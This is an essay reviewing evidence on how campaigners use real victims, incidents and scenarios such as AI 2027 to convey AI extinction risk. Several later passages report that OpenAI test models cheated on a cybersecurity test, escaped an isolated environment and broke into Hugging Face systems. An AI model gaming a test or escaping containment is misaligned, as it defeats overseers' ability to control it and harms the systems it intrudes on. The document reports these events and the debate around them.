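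Kokotajlo has since moved his median for AGI from 2028 to about 2030. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and clarified that it assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down.

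In the same update, the team compares the story with events and estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was mostly accurate. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. The story put Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and the real gap was about seven months. The story was too optimistic about security at the leading company, and it overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

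The team is grading its own work, and its 70–90% figure depends on which measures it includes. Still, these results are better than Marcus expected. He thought AI agents would spend years in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase. By April 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times faster at coding. Kokotajlo thinks the true figure is closer to two, and METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of only 4–20% in a study it thought understated the effect. Even so, agents are well past the demo stage. Marcus was right that the schedule would slip, but so far it has slipped by a few months.

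However, the predictions that can be checked so far are the easier ones. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are "substantially more grounded than what follows", because they mostly extend existing trends. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December, and most people die in 2030. Getting 2026 roughly right makes the next steps more credible, but it is weak evidence about what goals an AI would have or whether it would kill anyone.

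### Whether imagined victims displace real ones

AI already harms people, for example when a biased system wrongly turns someone down for a job. In 2024 the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues argued in "AI and the falling sky" that talk of extinction risks drawing attention away from harms like these. If they are right, a scenario with invented victims can take concern away from real ones even if its author is careful about probabilities.

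In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which more than 10,000 people read news headlines about AI. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

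This is good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It doesn't fully answer Jecker and colleagues, because legislatures have limited time and charities have limited budgets, even if an individual's concern can grow. Headlines are also much shorter than *AI 2027*, which might hold a reader's attention for an hour or more.

There is less evidence on how much people change their minds about the risk itself. At a Harvard event in 2026, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and their initial estimate was far above that of the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey. The Harvard survey also had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from being in a room full of worried people or from guessing which answer the organisers wanted.

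## Using real people and real incidents to convey AI risk

AI has already harmed people, so campaigners who want an identified victim can point to a real one. But these harms did not come from an AI takeover, so a campaigner who uses the victims' stories to warn about extinction is relying on concern about one kind of harm to carry over to another. There is some evidence that such stories raise concern about AI, but much less that this concern extends to extinction.

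### One victim or many

Tabi Ward and colleagues ran a direct test for Ward's honours thesis. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them to keep length and tone consistent. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. In the US, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

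Concern rose whichever version people read, but more after the single-victim stories. The difference looks small, at .06 on the measure of concern (p = .016). Replications of the donation experiments have mostly failed to find even that large an effect, although telling a researcher that you are concerned is easier than giving money away.

Ward and colleagues think the single-victim stories worked better because they were more vivid. The text of their summary says readers found these stories more vivid, but a chart caption says less vivid. The caption is probably a slip, because the reported statistics fit the text unless vivid stories make people less concerned. Even if the text is right, the team measured vividness but did not vary it separately, so something else about the single-victim stories could have caused the difference.

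None of the stories was about extinction. The closest was about a nerve agent designed by AI, and its single-victim version was the most compelling story in the study. The nerve agent story was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. So a victim may not have to be real. But a nerve agent is a more frightening subject than a biased camera, and one story is not enough evidence that invented victims generally work better.

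### The case for starting with present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should try to rouse the public by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. They are themselves campaigners who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they think worry about everyday harms is the quicker way to get laws that would help.

Part of their evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, despite open letters from famous scientists and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets were widely covering the death of Adam Raine.

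Raine was a sixteen-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families have brought similar suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

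An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, alleging that he had become dependent on one of them. The company expressed sorrow at his death but contested the claims. She had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

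The timing of the searches is suggestive, but other results in the same data weaken the argument. News coverage in October 2024 of Setzer's death, and in April 2023 of a Belgian man's, also led people to search for "AI suicide", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero both times. Raine's case may have been different because so many people use ChatGPT, or because of other AI news that month. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches are volatile and may not lead to lasting political action.

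Their other evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would get people to do something like sign a petition. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

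Nobody in the survey signed anything. The method only compares messages with one another, so the messages about extinction may have had some effect even though they came last. The success of the jobs theme may not matter much politically. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

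The survey is even weaker as evidence for using victims. One message was a short personal story, in which the speaker says that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real". It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. One sentence from an unnamed speaker is hardly a fair test of storytelling, but Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's subject matters more than its presentation.

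### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a psychological reason for avoiding talk of extinction. According to terror management theory, reminders of our own death make us cling defensively to what we already believe. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention but then make them dismiss the message.

The research behind this theory is in dispute. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, found that different statistical methods often led to conflicting conclusions. Some of the studies seem to show real effects, but most studies were too small to detect such effects reliably, and many of the individual results may be spurious. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the theory applies to messages about AI.

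The theory also fits poorly with their best example. A teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, yet they say it drew an extraordinary response. People may find it easier to read about someone else's death than their own, though many parents would disagree.

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation found no sign that people shut out warnings about catastrophic AI risk. It assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles on the subject: one alarming, one hopeful, and one that moved from fear to hope. The alarming article raised people's estimates of the risk most, even though they found it less credible. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for regulation, with no significant difference between them.

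Nuclear war is another awkward case, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* drew attention to a threat to civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people could remember the bombing of their own cities. If they are right, AI campaigners lack a precedent, which is not quite the same as lacking an identifiable victim.

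### A precedent without a victim

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate consequences were limited, and newspapers had no injured person to photograph.

The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The late July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In a second round in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the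 Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This suggests that a real event can make catastrophe believable without an identifiable victim, but the evidence is weak. Engagious did not publish scores or the number of participants, and there was no control group. The second script also differed in other ways. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

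Participants in the second round started mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They seem to have used these stories to understand something that had really happened, whereas Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint was about people who treat films as evidence.

Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who only wants those laws may not need to convince anybody that extinction is likely.

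Campaigners cannot count on hearing about such precedents. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this one. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

### Campaigners, their children and the reader

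Everyone alive would be a victim of extinction, so campaigners can also point to themselves or their families. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a girl who had just lost a tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking the girl would not get to grow up. Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* (2026) starts from a similar worry, because Roher was about to become a father.

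The girl in the essay is in no more danger than any other child. The essay gives readers a particular person to think about, and those who have children can easily imagine their own in her place.

An experiment about climate change gives some reason to doubt that this changes what people do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,654 American parents two possible versions of 2050, one with little action on climate change and one with a lot. Some parents read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child, using the child's real name, age and location.

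Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Using the parent's own child made no difference. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which might discourage people from working towards it.

The result is not conclusive. The analysis excluded nearly a third of the parents who had passed the initial checks, because they had not read both scenarios, and it could have missed small effects. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who wrote a letter to their future child donated more than people who saw a general message. Writing a letter may affect a parent more than receiving one from a machine. The child in these letters has also survived to 2050, which is what a parent who fears extinction doubts.

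Another approach makes the reader the victim. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised simulations, created with AI, of two long-term risks: disruption to satellites and problems with science funding. People who imagined a day without reliable satellites noticed links to payments and navigation that they had not considered before. The simulations made both risks feel more than a third of a standard deviation closer than a story written by experts did. Their effect on attitudes was less dependable. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite risk and divided people more by ideology, so many participants may have already made up their minds about it.

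AI risk once got little coverage, like the satellites, but it now gets far more, so a story about a reader's own future may change opinions less. In both studies, feelings changed more easily than the attitudes or choices that campaigners hope to influence.

### Whether the remedies would prevent a catastrophe

People moved by Adam Raine's death will want to prevent more deaths like his. The obvious remedies, such as parental controls and age limits, would do nothing about an AI that escapes human control. Character.AI has already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which may protect teenagers but does not change the rest of the industry's work.

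Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public anger can also produce broader laws. Safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection could begin as responses to harmful chatbots and later help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually merged into one agenda. But they admit that this isn't automatic, and that campaigns could stall after winning age restrictions or "symbolic bans".

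So far the lawsuits look more like the narrow outcome. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled. Such claims treat ChatGPT as another harmful consumer product. Even if the families win and establish that AI companies are liable, the AI Futures Project's scenario exercise suggests that fear of lawsuits might not restrain a company in a close race with China.

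Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that American regulators drew too narrow a lesson from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They banned box-cutters from planes, when the more useful lesson was that unexpected disasters happen. People who learn about AI risk from one death may likewise learn only how to prevent deaths like it.

The Hugging Face incident is a better example in this respect. The experts Booth interviewed called for stronger containment, live monitoring and compulsory disclosure, and people who worry about losing control of AI want much the same things.

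### Grief and accuracy

Campaigns also raise the question of what campaigners owe the bereaved. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, opened a press release about a fifteen-year-old's death with a quotation from the child's parent that ends "I can no longer talk to mine". The allegations in that case are unproven too, but the parent is speaking about their own child, in support of a lawsuit over the death.

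Using a family's story is different for people whose main concern is extinction, because a family that agrees to speak about chatbot safety has not agreed to have its story used to illustrate AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues write that a case like Raine's "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity", which is an uncomfortable way to describe a boy's death in a paper about effective messages. Campaigners could reasonably answer that silence would not help the families either. But they should at least ask the family first, and say plainly that the death was not an example of the catastrophe they fear.

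A story can also raise concern without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that Raine's case may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example, but they still recommend using such cases. Ward and colleagues avoid saying whether greater concern is good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

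If the public underrates the risk of extinction, a story that frightens people may bring their views closer to the truth. But the same story would frighten them just as much if the risk were tiny, so their reaction isn't evidence of its size. Besides stories about victims, talks and discussions can also change minds. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) became more worried after a talk and a two-sided conversation.

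The Hugging Face story is accurate in outline, but a campaigner can easily tell it misleadingly. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but a listener who hears that an AI "escaped" may imagine that it wanted its freedom. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. On her account, poor security was a large part of the problem. Several experts said that OpenAI had released too little detail for outsiders to judge how serious the incident was.

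### Small disasters as an upper limit

An argument in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter may undermine the case for using real people and incidents to convey AI risk. People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance, even when the government subsidises it heavily. Research from the 1960s suggested that they could not imagine a flood worse than those they had experienced, so recent floods set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Dams and levees stopped the small floods, so people felt safe and took fewer precautions. The rare large floods then did so much damage that the average yearly loss went up.

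Yudkowsky concluded that people do not reason from small hazards to large ones. If so, people who read stories about chatbots harming teenagers could conclude that this is what AI risk means. In the University of Zurich experiments with news headlines, people already worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. More stories about present harms might widen that gap.

In the focus groups, by contrast, hearing about a limited incident made participants take much larger ones more seriously. This may be because the script took them from present problems to Hugging Face and then to catastrophe, whereas people on a flood plain had to imagine the larger flood themselves. The kind of incident may also matter. A bigger flood differs only in size, but a model that breaks out of a test shows that something people had dismissed as science fiction can happen. A chatbot's part in a suicide does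 not show that, even if a court confirms it.

But the participants were hearing about their first escape, and Engagious recorded their reactions during the session, whereas the people on the flood plains had lived with floods for years. If AI systems keep escaping and nothing terrible follows, the public may come to see escapes as an ordinary nuisance, and companies that fix each one may feel safe enough to give the next model more freedom.
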